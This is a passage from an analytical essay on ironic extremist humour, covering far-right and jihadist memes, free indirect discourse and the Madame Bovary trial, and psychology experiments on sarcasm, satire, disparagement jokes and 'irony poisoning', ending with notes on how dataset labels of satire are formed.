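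Crawford and colleagues suggest that users who move from 4chan to smaller sites may meet progressively more overt material, but they couldn't follow anonymous users between sites, so this is a guess. Some of the widely spread images were also rare, including one that reached six sites but appeared in only 11 posts. They did find undisguised antisemitic essays circulating on the same boards as the jokes.

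### Jihadist jokes in Indonesia

Ambiguous extremist humour also appears outside the far right and anonymous sites. Jonathan Suseno Sarwono's *Meme-To-Radicalisation Pipeline* (GNET, November 2026) examines Indonesian posts on TikTok and Instagram that mix footage from the Islamic State (ISIS) with jokes about everyday economic complaints. Many use jihadist *nasheeds*, militant Islamic devotional songs, as the soundtrack.

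Sarwono collected the posts between March and August 2026, beginning with searches for particular songs and for phrases that combine Indonesian slang with extremist terms. Sarwono then followed the platforms' recommendations to similar accounts, and read the comments under the most popular posts to separate people enjoying dark humour from people who approved of the propaganda.

Most of the creators seemed to have no real ties to ISIS. Sarwono still considers the trend dangerous, because it makes the group's symbols familiar and gives real sympathisers a place to find one another. The method starts from jihadist songs and follows recommendations outward, so it is better suited to finding out who uses this material than how common it is. It may also miss the ties of careful sympathisers, who would leave little evidence of them online.

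Real sympathisers also make jokes like these. GNET (2024) describes ISIS supporters in Southeast Asia who use humorous memes to attract young people and to hide their message from platforms and the police. So a cheerful video with a militant soundtrack could come from a sympathiser or from someone who isn't one.

El Ghifari's *Jihadi Nasheed on Indonesian TikTok* compares how creators use two jihadi songs. They paired the first, by a singer affiliated with al-Qaeda in the Arabian Peninsula, with cartoon figures in balaclavas, video game clips and sketches about bravely facing ghosts. Commenters mentioned playing the same game, and a few asked who the people in the lyrics were. Creators paired the second, which refers to a 2001 battle in Afghanistan, with slow, solemn montages of fighters and flags. This contrast suggests that some of the difference between joking and reverence is visible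 in how creators use the songs. El Ghifari concludes that none of this amounts to "a neat radicalisation pipeline", although repeated exposure may make militant images seem ordinary.

### Mask, play or mixture

Researchers explain ironic extremism in three main ways. One is that people use irony to hide beliefs they sincerely hold. Anglin's guide is the best evidence for this, and Spencer's excuse for the salutes fits it too. Another example is the man who murdered 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, in March 2019. He announced on 8chan that it was "time to stop shitposting" (posting crude or absurd jokes) and make a real effort. The manifesto he linked to was full of the board's in-jokes.

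These cases show that some people who make these jokes are sincere. They can't show how many, because we know about these men through the instructions they published, the movement they led or the people they killed. The evidence leaves out anyone who posted the same jokes for a year, got bored and left.

A second view is that irony is play among people who share no doctrine. *Animating Irony* argues that people can take part in 4chan without believing in any ideology, as long as they know the local conventions well. It compares this to improvised theatre, in which each performer accepts what the last one said and adds to it. This would explain how jokes become more extreme without anyone's opinions changing, since each player only has to outdo the previous post. The Indonesian creators with no ties to ISIS seem to be playing in this way, as do the gamers who treat a militant song as background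 music.

The players keep choosing the same victims, which counts against the play theory. CREST lists Black people and other ethnic minorities, Jewish people, women and LGBTQ people as the targets of the memes it studied, and a group with no shared attitude might be expected to spread its insults more evenly. Defenders of the theory can reply that people who enjoy breaking taboos will choose the strongest ones, which protect the groups that have suffered most. Prejudice and taboo-breaking would therefore lead to roughly the same targets. The long essays about Jewish conspiracies are harder to explain as play, because they contain no joke for anyone to join in.

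The third view is that the people using irony are a mixture, and some of them mean what they say. The Boogaloo Bois, a loose American network of gun enthusiasts hostile to the police, are an example. Their name comes from a joke on 4chan's /k/ board about a second American civil war, "Civil War 2: Electric Boogaloo", after the 1984 sequel to a breakdancing film. Users distorted "boogaloo" into "big igloo" and "big luau", which is why members wore Hawaiian shirts to protests. *Animating Irony* describes members who disavow violence, sincerely or otherwise, members who think the war is inevitable and members who want to start it. Some imagine a revolution and others a race war. One supporter, Steve Carrillo, went on a rampage in California and wrote "Boog" on a car in his own blood.

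A single person can also be sincere and ironic about the same thing, as Payton Gendron seems to have been. Days before he murdered ten Black people at a supermarket in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, he wrote on the chat service Discord that "this entire thing is a meme" and that he was doing "a high quality shitpost". He plainly meant to carry out the attack. The mask theory would treat these remarks as a disguise, but they hid very little, because he was describing the planned murders themselves as a joke.

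The mixture theory fits the evidence best because it allows for both Anglin and the gamers. But this is partly because some mixture will fit almost any evidence until someone estimates the proportions. Anonymity makes the proportions hard to estimate, and they probably differ between boards and change over time, partly because some people start out joking and become believers.

### The stance of a thread

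If the mixture theory is right, a thread often has no single stance. On the forum where people go to laugh at bigots, 2% of the posts about putting left-handers on a bus are sincere. If 100 different people each post one of these in the same thread, and each person's sincerity is independent of the others', then on average two of them want left-handers gone. The chance that none of them do is 0.98^100, or about 13%, so there is an 87% chance that the thread contains at least one sincere demand.

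Someone in the thread therefore probably endorses the expulsion, but a typical post does not. Both are correct answers to "what is the stance of this thread?", which can reasonably be read as asking whether anyone endorses the expulsion or whether a typical post does. Some of the remaining posters are ridiculing bigots, which is a condemning stance, and others are repeating the gag without taking a stance.

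The independence assumption is too simple, since sincere bigots tend to find each other. If they gather in a few threads, most threads will contain none of them. The forum's average would still be 2%, but almost no thread would have a rate close to that.

The same estimate can also describe two different situations. Suppose each post in an anonymous thread has an estimated 2% chance of being serious. If one person wrote every post, the thread is probably all a joke, with a small chance that it is all serious. If 100 people wrote it, a small part of it is probably serious. Better evidence about the author would remove the uncertainty in the first case, but in the second, evidence about each of the 100 people would still show a mix of stances.

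The participants don't know the mixture either. The man who wants left-handers gone may take the laughing faces under his post for agreement, while the people who left them think he is playing along well. A newcomer might read 212 days of the gag, conclude that the forum is serious and post "Day 213" in earnest. His post would look like the next instalment of the joke, both to the other posters and in any dataset that includes the thread.

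## Free indirect discourse, where a character's views appear in the narrator's sentences

When Emma Bovary looks in the mirror and rejoices at having a lover, she plainly means it, but Flaubert puts her delight into sentences that look like the narrator's own. A reader has to decide whose view each phrase expresses, and the answer may reveal nothing about what Flaubert thought. Satire and forum jokes pose a different problem, because their readers have to work out whether the writer means what he says.

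### How the grammar works

Writing one thought in three forms shows how novelists do this. Suppose a novel has a shopkeeper, Mrs Pell, who distrusts left-handers, and a boy in her shop picks up a pencil with his left hand.

- Direct discourse: She thought, "I will have to lock up the scissors now. Oh, these wretched left-handers!"
- Indirect discourse: She thought that she would have to lock up the scissors then, and that left-handers were wretched.
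- Free indirect discourse: She would have to lock up the scissors now. Oh, these wretched left-handers!

In direct discourse, everything inside the quotation marks is from Mrs Pell's point of view. "I" refers to her, and "now" refers to the moment when she is thinking.

In indirect discourse, the novelist puts the thought after "she thought that" and changes the grammar to suit a narrator who looks back on Mrs Pell from outside. "I" becomes "she", "will" becomes "would" and "now" becomes "then". The novelist also has to drop "Oh", because English doesn't allow an exclamation after "that".

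In free indirect discourse, the novelist drops both the quotation marks and "she thought that". The pronoun and the tense are still the narrator's, but "now", "oh", "these" and "wretched" are Mrs Pell's. *In someone else's shoes*, by Kaiser and Cohen, gives the example "He would go home tomorrow", about a man called Peter who is tired of sleeping on a friend's couch. "Would" is the tense of a narrator looking back, but "tomorrow" means the day after the one Peter is living through. A narrator speaking only for himself would have to say "the next day".

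Mrs Pell's exclamation has no personal pronoun or verb, so putting it in the narrator's person and tense doesn't change its wording. Anyone who read it alone in an excerpt would see an insult to left-handers, with no sign that the view was Mrs Pell's.

People also use the form outside novels. Schmid (2024), in *Free Indirect Discourse. German and Russian Literature*, thinks it began in everyday storytelling, where people describing what happened to someone else tend to slip into that person's point of view. Someone might write on a forum, "My aunt refused the taxi. She wasn't going to let a left-hander drive her about." The second sentence gives the aunt's reason in something like her own words, though the nephew who wrote it may be ashamed of her.

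### Cues, and why none of them is decisive

The most reliable cue to free indirect discourse is a word such as "now", "here" or "tomorrow" in a past-tense sentence, where it can only refer to the character's time or place. Exclamations, questions, unfinished sentences, slang and loaded words such as "wretched" also suggest a character's voice. Kaiser and Cohen add words of doubt, such as "probably". Readers normally expect a narrator to know what happened in the story, so a guess suggests that the thought is a character's.

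Each of these cues can mislead. A narrator may pity a character, so "poor girl" can be the narrator's own phrase. In Otto Ludwig's novel *Between Sky and Earth* (1856), the all-knowing narrator keeps interrupting with exclamations and rhetorical questions, and the characters' thoughts fill much of the book. Schmid quotes a critic who sometimes could not tell whether he was reading the narrator's words or a character's thoughts. Vocabulary doesn't separate the characters from the narrator in Goethe's *The Elective Affinities* (1809), because they think in much the same language.

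Pronouns and tense don't always show whose view a sentence expresses. In a first-person novel, "I" can be the person telling the story or the same person years earlier, and Schmid finds a German example of free indirect discourse from 1803 that stays in the present tense. Chinese has no grammatical tense, according to *How Quotation Types Shape Classic Novel Reading in Chinese* (2025), and novelists writing in it often signal a character's viewpoint with verbs of seeing and hearing.

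Translators can add or remove cues to whose view a sentence expresses. In Project Gutenberg's English version of the Bovary trial, the sentence in which Emma is at last to know the joys of love ends with an exclamation mark, a sign of her excitement. The French that Holm quotes from the trial has a full stop instead. It still has *enfin*, "at last", which suggests someone who has been waiting, but a sympathetic narrator could use the word too.

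Schmid concludes that readers have to decide by interpretation whether a passage belongs to the narrator or the character, unless it has many striking markers. Harris (2021) proposes that readers assume by default that a sentence expresses the speaker's perspective, and switch to someone else's only when the context gives them enough cues. They then keep the new perspective across sentences for as long as it makes sense.

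If this is right, readers may need a cue from several sentences earlier to tell whose view a prejudiced phrase expresses. Someone who has read the chapter from the start will attribute "these wretched left-handers" to Mrs Pell, but someone who starts at that sentence will attribute it to the narrator by default.

### One voice or two

Scholars have disagreed about how many voices such sentences contain since they first described the form. The linguist Ann Banfield argues that they contain only one. In conversation, an exclamation such as "oh" expresses the feeling of the person who says it. In a free indirect sentence, it expresses the feeling of a character referred to as "she", who isn't speaking. Banfield concludes that nobody is speaking, and that the sentence represents the character's mind directly, without a narrator.

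The Russian critic Mikhail Bakhtin argued that free indirect discourse contains two voices. He called it a "hybrid construction" that mixes two utterances, two styles and two systems of belief. Schmid develops this by sorting a passage's features into those that come from the narrator and those that come from the character. Even in passages very close to a character, the third-person pronoun comes from the narrator. The narrator can also colour the character's thoughts with its own judgment, which makes humour, irony and satire possible. Defenders of the one-voice view tend to think novelists use the form more to create sympathy than to mock.

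Banfield's theory does not easily explain the example of the aunt and the taxi. It treats the form as specific to fiction, but if people talk this way about their relatives, the form can have a speaker. The weakness of the two-voice theory is that it allows the narrator a judgment that may not show in the words, so a reader who expects mockery can always find some.

The theories lead to different ways of attributing a prejudiced phrase. For Banfield, "wretched" is Mrs Pell's alone. Nobody asserts or denies in that sentence that left-handers are wretched, so a curator would be wrong to label it as either endorsing or condemning the insult. The novelist is responsible for it much as a playwright is for a villain's lines, and any evidence of the novelist's stance has to come from the rest of the book.

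If the sentence contains two voices, the narrator's attitude matters too. The narrator might be repeating Mrs Pell's words with contempt, as Sperber and Wilson's ironist echoes a thought she rejects, or with amused affection, or because he agrees. The sentence could then express his stance, but the words would be the same in all three cases. And because the narrator isn't the author, the novelist may disagree with Mrs Pell even if the narrator agrees with her.

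Courts have sometimes attributed characters' views to the author. In 1999 a Paris court convicted the novelist Mathieu Lindon over a novel that it found defamatory of Jean-Marie Le Pen, the leader of the far-right National Front. One passage, about demonstrators outside a courtroom, begins with what would be enough "for them" and goes on, without quotation marks, to describe Le Pen as the leader of a gang of killers. The court held that Lindon had not made it clear enough that these were the demonstrators' thoughts. It treated the missing attribution as evidence against him, although free indirect discourse omits attribution by definition.

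### The trial of *Madame Bovary*

Flaubert's novel first appeared in six instalments in the *Revue de Paris*, between October and December 1856. The editors feared the censors and cut some of it, including a scene in which Emma and her second lover, Léon, ride through Rouen in a closed cab. The government prosecuted anyway, accusing Flaubert of offending public morals with lascivious scenes and of offending religion by mixing sensual images with sacred things.

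Pinard, prosecuting, began with the problem of judging a novel by excerpts. If this were a newspaper article, he said, the judges could see at once "where the fault began and where it ended". A novel was too long to read aloud, but if he read only the worst passages, the defence could accuse him of hiding what came before and after them. He decided to tell the whole plot first and then read from four scenes: the affair with Rodolphe, Emma's return to religion, the affair with Léon and her death.

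After reading out the mirror passage, Pinard told the court that Emma's praise of adultery was more dangerous and immoral than the adultery itself. He said it was worse even than the lovers' later meetings at night.

Sénard, who defended the book as moral, answered the complaint that Emma's joy goes uncorrected at the time. In an image quoted by Holm, he said that Flaubert would have been untruthful if he had made readers taste the bitterness of the drink while the cup was still at her lips. In Sénard's view, Flaubert had to show the intoxication first and the consequences later.

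The two lawyers were, in effect, on opposite sides of the later dispute about whether free indirect discourse has one voice or two. Sénard heard two, an upright author's and a foolish woman's. Pinard heard only Emma's, and objected because no other voice corrected her. For Banfield, the one-voice reading would mean that the narrator asserted nothing, but for Pinard the single voice was close to the centre of the offence.

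The court acquitted Flaubert in February 1857. The judges accepted that his plan was moral in principle but thought it called for more severe language. Later that year, according to Walkley in *La Censure sous le Second Empire*, a court convicted Charles Baudelaire of offending public morals over six poems in *Les Fleurs du mal*.

### Did the style cause the trial?

Jauss thought it largely caused the accusation, by misleading Pinard about whose thoughts he was reading. Holm's objection holds for the mirror passage, but Jauss's explanation fits another part of the speech better. At a ball, Emma stares at an old duke who is said to have been a lover of Marie-Antoinette, and the text continues, "he had lived at Court and slept in the bed of queens!" The exclamation sounds like the awe of a farmer's daughter at her first grand party. Pinard treated it as a claim about history, protesting that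 there were only suspicions about the queen and asking what authority anyone had to establish them as fact.

So Pinard could recognise a character's thoughts when it suited his argument and overlook them when it didn't. Pierre-Louis Rey, whom Holm also quotes, makes a similar point about a sentence in which Emma finds in adultery all the dullness of marriage. Rey says that Pinard either didn't see or refused to see that marriage was dull only in Emma's eyes.

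LaCapra (1982), in *Madame Bovary on Trial*, argues that the court treated the novel as an ordinary offence against morals when its offence was an "ideological crime", because it cast doubt on the beliefs about family and religion that the court relied on to judge it. In a passage that Holm quotes, LaCapra attributes part of this effect to Flaubert's style, which moves between sympathy and irony, sometimes so slightly that nobody can say which it is, and so makes it hard for readers to reach a firm judgment of the characters.

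Holm accepts much of this, but notes that LaCapra repeated Jauss's account of Pinard apparently without checking it. Holm thinks the scandal came from hearing an unrepentant heroine in her own terms, with no moralising author to correct her.

There are other explanations for the prosecution. Flaubert at first believed that he was a pretext, and that the government was really after the *Revue de Paris*, whose liberal and republican views it disliked. LaCapra replies that this doesn't explain why the authorities persisted, and he takes the lack of a full explanation as a sign that people at the trial had motives they were not aware of. This is a weak argument, since gaps in the record are common and don't favour any particular motive. Baudelaire's conviction also counts against making the style the main cause, because it shows that a French court in 1857 could find poems immoral even though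 they had no free indirect narration.

There is better evidence that the style affected how people judged the book. Holm shows that two of the best critics in France read it very differently. Charles-Augustin Sainte-Beuve thought Flaubert mocked Emma without mercy, and complained that no character represented goodness. Baudelaire also noticed the harshness, but he called Emma truly great. He ridiculed critics who wanted a character to voice the author's conscience, and said that a real work of art needs no prosecutor's speech.

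### What reading experiments have found

Critics have often assumed that free indirect discourse leads readers to side with a character. Experiments can test whether readers notice that a view belongs to a character, and whether they then see things from the character's position. Testing whether they come to share the view is much harder.

Kaiser and Cohen used ambiguous pronouns to test whether 36 people would read certain words as a character's thoughts. In "Mary looked woefully at Elizabeth. She was sick", either woman could be ill. If "Poor girl" is added before "she was sick" and readers take it as Mary's thought, they should be more likely to say Elizabeth is ill, because Mary would be pitying her. Other items used "probably" as the cue. Participants answered questions such as "Who was sick?" on a six-point scale with one character at each end.

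Both cues made participants significantly more likely to choose the person the thought would be about. Phrases such as "poor girl" may have had the stronger effect. People who did better on a separate test of imagining a scene from different positions were also more sensitive to these phrases, but not to "probably". Kaiser and Cohen suggest that emotional words lead readers to imagine themselves in a character's place, while words of doubt only lead them to reason about who knows what. The evidence is indirect because participants said who was ill, not who felt the pity.

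*How Quotation Types Shape Classic Novel Reading in Chinese* tested the two-voice theory by analysing the eye movements of 33 students as they read 48 passages adapted from the Four Great Classical Novels, among them *Journey to the West*. Each passage appeared in direct speech with or without quotation marks, or in free indirect form. The researchers also varied how a character referred to a relative. The young general Nezha, for example, referred to his father either as "father" or by his name, Li Jing, which is very rude in Chinese.

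Nezha would not call his father "Li Jing", but a narrator could. If readers of free indirect discourse hear both voices, "father" and "Li Jing" should both be acceptable and take about equally long to read. Instead, names slowed readers down in the later measures, such as total reading time, whichever form the passage took. Total reading time on the critical word was also about a third of a standard deviation shorter in free indirect passages than in direct speech.

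The researchers conclude that free indirect discourse did not produce two voices in these texts, and that readers process it mainly from the narrator's position. The first conclusion follows from their prediction, but the second fits the result poorly. Readers who had taken the narrator's position should have read "Li Jing" without delay, so the delay at the name suggests that they were reading with Nezha's manners in mind.

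The team's preliminary tests gave more mixed results. Sixty people rated how acceptable the sentences were on a seven-point scale. Using the name instead of "father" lowered the rating by 3.35 points in direct speech but by only 1.95 in free indirect discourse, where the narrator might be the one using the name. The gap is probably somewhat exaggerated, because the researchers had dropped direct-speech items in which the name sounded acceptable but had not done the same for free indirect ones.

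When asked whose perspective a free indirect sentence represented, another 36 people chose "the narrator" or "both" significantly more often than "the character". The researchers also describe earlier questionnaires in which many readers reported both perspectives, about a third of participants in one case. They suggest that readers may notice a second voice only when they have time to reflect. Offering "both" as an answer may also give people the idea.

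The evidence mostly weighs against the critics' assumption that free indirect discourse leads readers to adopt a character's position. In 2017 Salem, Weskott and Holler compared it with first-person narration and with psycho-narration, where the narrator describes a character's mind in the narrator's own words. According to *How Quotation Types Shape Classic Novel Reading in Chinese*, free indirect discourse did not strongly encourage readers to take the character's perspective, whereas the other two forms did. Neither the pronoun experiment nor the eye-movement study asked whether readers agreed with a character, so they can't show whether the mirror passage makes readers view adultery more favorably.

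### An author who may have no attitude

Once readers realize that Swift doesn't mean what he says in *A Modest Proposal*, they only have to find his target. They learn much less about Flaubert's attitude by realizing that the joy in the mirror scene of *Madame Bovary* is Emma's. He could have written it to condemn her, to share her happiness for a moment, or to show how a woman like her would feel, without judging her.

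The third possibility had support at the time. Sainte-Beuve called the novel entirely impersonal and thought it had a moral that Flaubert had not looked for but readers could draw for themselves. If Sainte-Beuve was right, Flaubert took no stance toward Emma's view of adultery, and more research into Flaubert's opinions would not uncover one.

In a letter of 30 January 1857, Flaubert called Sénard's speech splendid, but this doesn't settle whether he had meant to condemn vice. He was a defendant who had just heard four hours of praise from his lawyer. LaCapra adds that an author can approve of an interpretation that his writing calls into question.

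## What ambiguous jokes do to the people who read and tell them

Short remarks offer the cleanest test of whether readers understand a writer's attitude, because a psychologist can ask the sender of a sarcastic e-mail what she meant, while nobody can ask Flaubert what he thought of Emma Bovary's joy.

### Sarcasm by e-mail and by voice

Kruger and colleagues (2005), in *Egocentrism over e-mail*, ran five experiments on how well people convey tone in writing. In the first, some participants sent sarcastic and serious remarks to a partner by e-mail, and others delivered theirs by voice. The partner judged whether each remark was sarcastic or serious, and guessing would be right half the time. Both groups of senders expected their partners to be right about 78% of the time. Listeners were right about 73% of the time, but e-mail readers only about 56%.

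The e-mail senders were too confident because they already knew what tone they intended. Someone who types "great, another meeting" sarcastically hears the sarcasm while typing and finds it hard to imagine the words without it. Kruger and colleagues call this egocentrism, and their last two experiments support the explanation. Defoe may have made the same mistake with his High Church zealot, whose absurdity was obvious to Defoe because he had invented him.

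So a missing winking face is weak evidence of bad faith, because someone joking honestly may not imagine that anyone needs it. The 56% figure applies only to isolated remarks, though, and readers of a whole essay have much more context.

### Viewers who agreed with Archie Bunker

Longer works give readers more evidence, but readers also bring their own opinions to it. Norman Lear's hit 1970s American sitcom *All in the Family* centred on Archie Bunker, a bigot whom the show presented as ridiculous. According to Cinema Scholars' *The Societal Reception of ALL IN THE FAMILY*, CBS surveyed its audience and reported that most people enjoyed the programme and took no offence. The survey prompted the social psychologists Neil Vidmar and Milton Rokeach to study how viewers in the United States and Canada understood it.

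A study published in 1974, using one sample of teenagers and one of adults, found that viewers thought *All in the Family* was funny whether or not they were bigoted. But most of the bigoted viewers did not see it as satire, Longreads reports. They took Archie's side, thought he won the arguments and saw nothing wrong with his racial slurs. Laughing at the show therefore didn't indicate whether a viewer had understood the satire.

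Vidmar and Rokeach compared people who already differed in their views. Their results show that prejudiced viewers interpreted the programme differently, but not that watching it made anyone more prejudiced.

### Stephen Colbert and the students

The comedian Stephen Colbert gave viewers fewer clues than Lear did. On *The Colbert Report* he played a conservative television pundit and rarely dropped the act. For *The Irony of Satire* (2009), LaMarre, Landreville and Beam showed 332 American undergraduates a three-minute clip in which Colbert interviews Amy Goodman, a liberal radio host. He introduces her as a "super liberal lefty", tells her that conservatives are right and liberals wrong, and defends placing reporters with army units in Iraq.

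The students then rated statements about Colbert from 1, strongly disagree, to 5, strongly agree. One statement was that he "pretends to be joking but really means what he says" about liberals being wrong. The average rating was 3.06, almost exactly neutral, although about 95% of the students watched the show at least sometimes. More conservative students were more likely to think Colbert meant it, to call him a conservative and to believe he disliked liberals. Conservatives and liberals found him equally funny.

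LaMarre told the WNYC Studios radio programme *Truth or Satire* that the press had widely misinterpreted this result. Conservatives did understand that the show was satire and that Colbert was parodying a conservative, but they believed his real target was liberal thinking.

LaMarre and colleagues attribute the pattern to motivated perception. In earlier experiments by other researchers, people looked at a drawing that could be a horse or a seal and tended to see whichever animal brought them a reward. Colbert's jokes are similarly ambiguous. He once asked what was wrong with the ice melting, since Greenland might then turn green. The conservative radio host Rush Limbaugh had made much the same argument in earnest. A viewer could take the joke as an attack on Limbaugh's position or on people who worry about the climate.

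After the researchers controlled for sex, race, age, income, party and viewing habits, a student's ideology explained about 6% of the variation in how sincere Colbert seemed. Ideology and these other factors together explained 23%, so most of the disagreement remained unexplained. Frequent viewers were somewhat less likely to think he meant what he said, perhaps because familiarity helped them or because people who got the joke kept watching.

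The researchers describe the study as an experiment, but every student saw the same clip, so it can only show how students' interpretations of it correlated with their politics. This limitation matters most for their boldest claim, that what students thought Colbert believed influenced their own opinions. Students who thought he favoured placing reporters with army units tended to favour it too. They might have adopted his supposed view, or they might equally have assumed that a comedian they liked agreed with them.

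### Jokes as permission

Most of the experiments on whether a joke changes how its audience behaves come from the psychologist Thomas Ford and his collaborators. They study disparagement humour, which belittles a person or group. According to prejudiced norm theory, which Ford and Ferguson (2004) set out in *Social Consequences of Disparagement Humor*, such jokes are unlikely to create prejudice but can make prejudiced people more tolerant of discrimination.

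According to the theory, a joke invites listeners not to judge its content as they would a serious remark. Listeners who go along with this infer that making light of discrimination is acceptable in that company. Prejudiced listeners go along more readily, and then express hostility they would normally hold back.

Ford described several experiments on sexist jokes in an article for The Conversation, *Q: Why did the woman cross the road?*. Men who scored high on hostile sexism, meaning antagonism toward women, were more tolerant of workplace harassment after sexist jokes than after neutral ones, and recommended deeper funding cuts to a women's organisation at their university. When Ford told participants to interpret the jokes as they would a serious message, the jokes had less effect on their tolerance.

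Ford and several colleagues later repeated the design with jokes about other groups. In one experiment, 101 non-Muslim Americans reported their feelings toward Muslims and then imagined being among chatting shop workers. One group read jokes that included two about Muslims, another read neutral jokes, and a third read serious remarks hostile to Muslims. All then read about a manager who sends a new employee in a burqa to the stockroom and tells her to dress "more American". Participants said how ashamed and self-critical they would feel if they had done the same.

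After the anti-Muslim jokes, the more prejudiced participants expected to feel much less bad about it. The standardised slope, where 0 means no association, was −0.63. It was −0.17 after the serious remarks and −0.07 after the neutral jokes, and neither was statistically distinguishable from zero. So serious hostile remarks did not loosen people's standards the way hostile jokes did.

The experiment gave less support to the theory's middle step, that jokes work by changing what people think their company will accept. If that is right, then after the anti-Muslim jokes, prejudice should also have had a stronger effect than in the other groups on participants' guesses about how others would judge the manager. The differences were in the predicted direction but were not statistically significant.

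Two further experiments tested which groups are vulnerable to more discrimination after people encounter jokes about them. The first asked 205 people to act as prison wardens and decide how much access prisoners should have to showers, books and visits. Anti-Muslim jokes strengthened the link between prejudice and harsh treatment of Muslim prisoners. Jokes about terrorists did not change how people treated terrorists, but they led prejudiced participants to treat Muslims more harshly, even though the jokes had not mentioned Muslims. In the second, 162 students divided a budget cut among campus organisations. Antigay jokes led the more prejudiced students to cut more from a gay and lesbian association, but jokes about racists did not lead students who disliked racists to cut more from a racist group.

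Ford's explanation is that society already approves of hostility to terrorists and racists, so a joke about them adds no permission. A joke can add permission only where norms are unsettled, as they are for hostility to Muslims, gay people and women. None of these experiments used jokes that mock bigots by imitating them, such as the left-hander gag on the forum for laughing at bigots. The theory suggests that the effect of such a joke would depend on how each reader takes it. A reader who sides with the imagined bigot, as some viewers sided with Archie, could take the joke as permission for hostility even though its author meant to mock the bigot.

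### A failed replication

In 2013 Manuela Thomae and Tendayi Viki reported that, after reading sexist jokes, men high in hostile sexism became more likely to say they would behave like the man in a series of date-rape scenarios. McLatchie and Thomae (2023), in *Sexist jokes don't appear to increase rape proclivity among men*, repeated the study twice with 530 men in total. They published their hypotheses and analysis plan in advance so that they could not change them after seeing the data.

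The original study had 107 participants, and its result only just reached statistical significance. Neither replication found the effect, and in both the results leaned slightly the other way. Combining all three studies gave a Bayes factor of 0.04, which means the results were about 25 times as probable if the jokes had no such effect on hostile men as if they had the predicted one. Hostile sexism itself still strongly predicted the men's answers.

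The replications have weaknesses. McLatchie and Thomae included no questions to check that participants were paying attention, though dropping 46 men who gave incoherent answers elsewhere barely changed the conclusions. The men also rated the supposedly neutral set of jokes as moderately sexist, which made the two conditions less different than intended. Both sets contained at least one sexist joke by design, so the comparison would miss some of the effect if a single joke is enough to signal that sexism is acceptable.

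McLatchie and Thomae don't think their results refute prejudiced norm theory as a whole, since they tested only a single, extreme outcome. But the results do cast doubt on other findings that rest on small samples. Ford's shop experiment had about 34 people in each group, and researchers need to run larger, preregistered versions of it before treating its slopes as reliable. There is suggestive evidence that jokes loosen standards among people who are already prejudiced, but the evidence that jokes make men more inclined to sexual violence is now poor.

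### Irony poisoning

Jokes can give people permission without changing their minds. "Irony poisoning" is the stronger idea that people who repeat hateful things as a joke for long enough come to believe them, or lose track of whether they do. The term spread after a 2018 New York Times article urged scholars to take the idea seriously.

The best-known case is an arson attack in Altena, in western Germany. In October 2015 Dirk Denkhaus, a young firefighter, and a friend set fire to a house where seven asylum seekers lived (Landgericht Hagen, *Prozessauftakt im Verfahren um den Brandanschlag auf eine Flüchtlingsunterkunft in Altena*). Neighbours raised the alarm and nobody was hurt, according to The Local. The regional court in Hagen convicted both men of aggravated arson and sentenced them to six and five years in prison. It rejected a charge of attempted murder because there was no evidence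 that they had meant to kill anyone, DW reported in *Arsonists target refugee homes* (2016).

The Times described how Denkhaus and his friends exchanged memes about foreigners almost constantly and "ironically" called one another "mein Führer". Over time, it said, they seemed to lose sight of the line between trolling and sincere hatred. But in another account, The New York Times' *Facebook Fueled Anti-Refugee Attacks in Germany, New Research Suggests*, prosecutors argue from the data on his phone that he had isolated himself in an online world of fear and anger. That explanation doesn't require irony, because a man who sincerely believes frightening rumours about refugees can come to hate them without ever having joked about them.

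Varis, in *On being diagnosed with irony poisoning*, objects that the diagnosis assumes online jokes meant nothing to begin with. People who circulate racist content may simply hold racist beliefs, and nobody should be surprised when they act on them. This is a serious problem for the Altena case, because friends can change how they talk without changing what they think. Someone who already hates foreigners may start with jokes while he finds out whether his friends agree, and drop the jokes once he trusts them. His messages would then move from irony to open hatred, just as they would if the jokes had caused the hatred.

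Varis's argument is too broad if it covers everyone who shares such material, since many of the Indonesian creators who joke with Islamic State footage seem to have no ties to the group. But it does show that we can't settle the matter from the order of the messages.

Leaked chats are the other main source of evidence. After the 2017 far-right rally in Charlottesville, Virginia, activists published logs from Discord servers that its supporters had used, and journalists have since searched such logs for members' accounts of how they came to their views. Members did not expect outsiders to read these accounts, but they were writing for fellow believers, who may reward a good conversion story. Someone who says he began by joking may be right, or he may prefer that story to admitting he was always a bigot. The Discord post quoted in *Animating Irony*, in which the Buffalo murderer called his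 plan a meme, is even less useful, because he wrote it days before the attack and it doesn't show what he believed when he began to joke.

Both kinds of evidence start from people who became extremists. Suppose one in every 10,000 men who share ironic racist memes goes on to commit an attack. If the rate is the same among similar men who never share them, the memes make no difference, but a reporter who examined the attackers' phones would still find plenty of memes. Only a comparison with the men who never share them could show that the memes make no difference, and neither the arson case nor the leaked chats include one.

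Experiments come closer to testing the idea, though they test weaker versions of it. *Humour Against Binge Drinking During the COVID-19 Pandemic*, a study of a health campaign, briefly summarises earlier work which found that telling disparaging jokes can strengthen the teller's stereotypes (beliefs about what a group is like) without changing their overall attitude to the group. Merely hearing such jokes may not change the listener's stereotypes or attitude. If these findings hold up, the left-hander gag poses more risk to the people who post it every day than to those who only read it.

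There is also a plausible route by which a joke could turn into a belief. LaMarre and colleagues suggest that people may remember what a satirist said after forgetting who said it, and with it that he was joking. They proposed this as a question for later research and did not test it. (Whether a language model trained on such jokes comes to endorse them is a different question, which needs experiments on models.)

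Long-term effects are the hardest to study. *Exposure to Political Disparagement Humor and Its Impact on Trust in Politicians* notes that earlier experiments on humour and politics measured only short-term effects, and it adds a follow-up after one week, but irony poisoning supposedly takes months or years. A proper test would record what people believe before they join a joking forum, ask them again at intervals, and compare them with similar people who never joined. Without such a test, irony poisoning remains a reasonable hypothesis illustrated by some vivid examples.

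### What a label of "satire" records

Someone who labels posts for a dataset is a reader like the ones in these experiments. A "satire" label records how the labeller took the text, and usually nobody has asked the author. Two people can come away from the same clip with opposite ideas of what the satirist thinks, as the students who watched Colbert did.

Dataset builders often collect several labels for each item and keep the majority answer. This helps only a little when individual readers are inaccurate. If each labeller were right 56% of the time, like the e-mail readers in Kruger's experiment, and they erred independently, a majority of five would be right about 61% of the time. Labellers who share a political outlook will not err independently. They may agree almost perfectly and all be wrong about the author, so high agreement may show only that the labellers resemble each other.

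The wording of the question matters as well. Liberal and conservative students would mostly have agreed that Colbert's interview was satire, but they disagreed about whom he was attacking. A dataset with a single "satire" box would have recorded only the agreement. A form with separate questions about whether the writer is joking and whose views the joke is against would preserve the disagreement, and recording each labeller's politics would help to explain it.

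Asking authors what they meant is better where possible, but it works only if they have no reason to lie. A sarcastic e-mailer will say what she meant, but if one of Anglin's writers told a labeller that a text was satire, that answer would be part of the deception.

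## How well software and language models detect irony, satire and a character's voice

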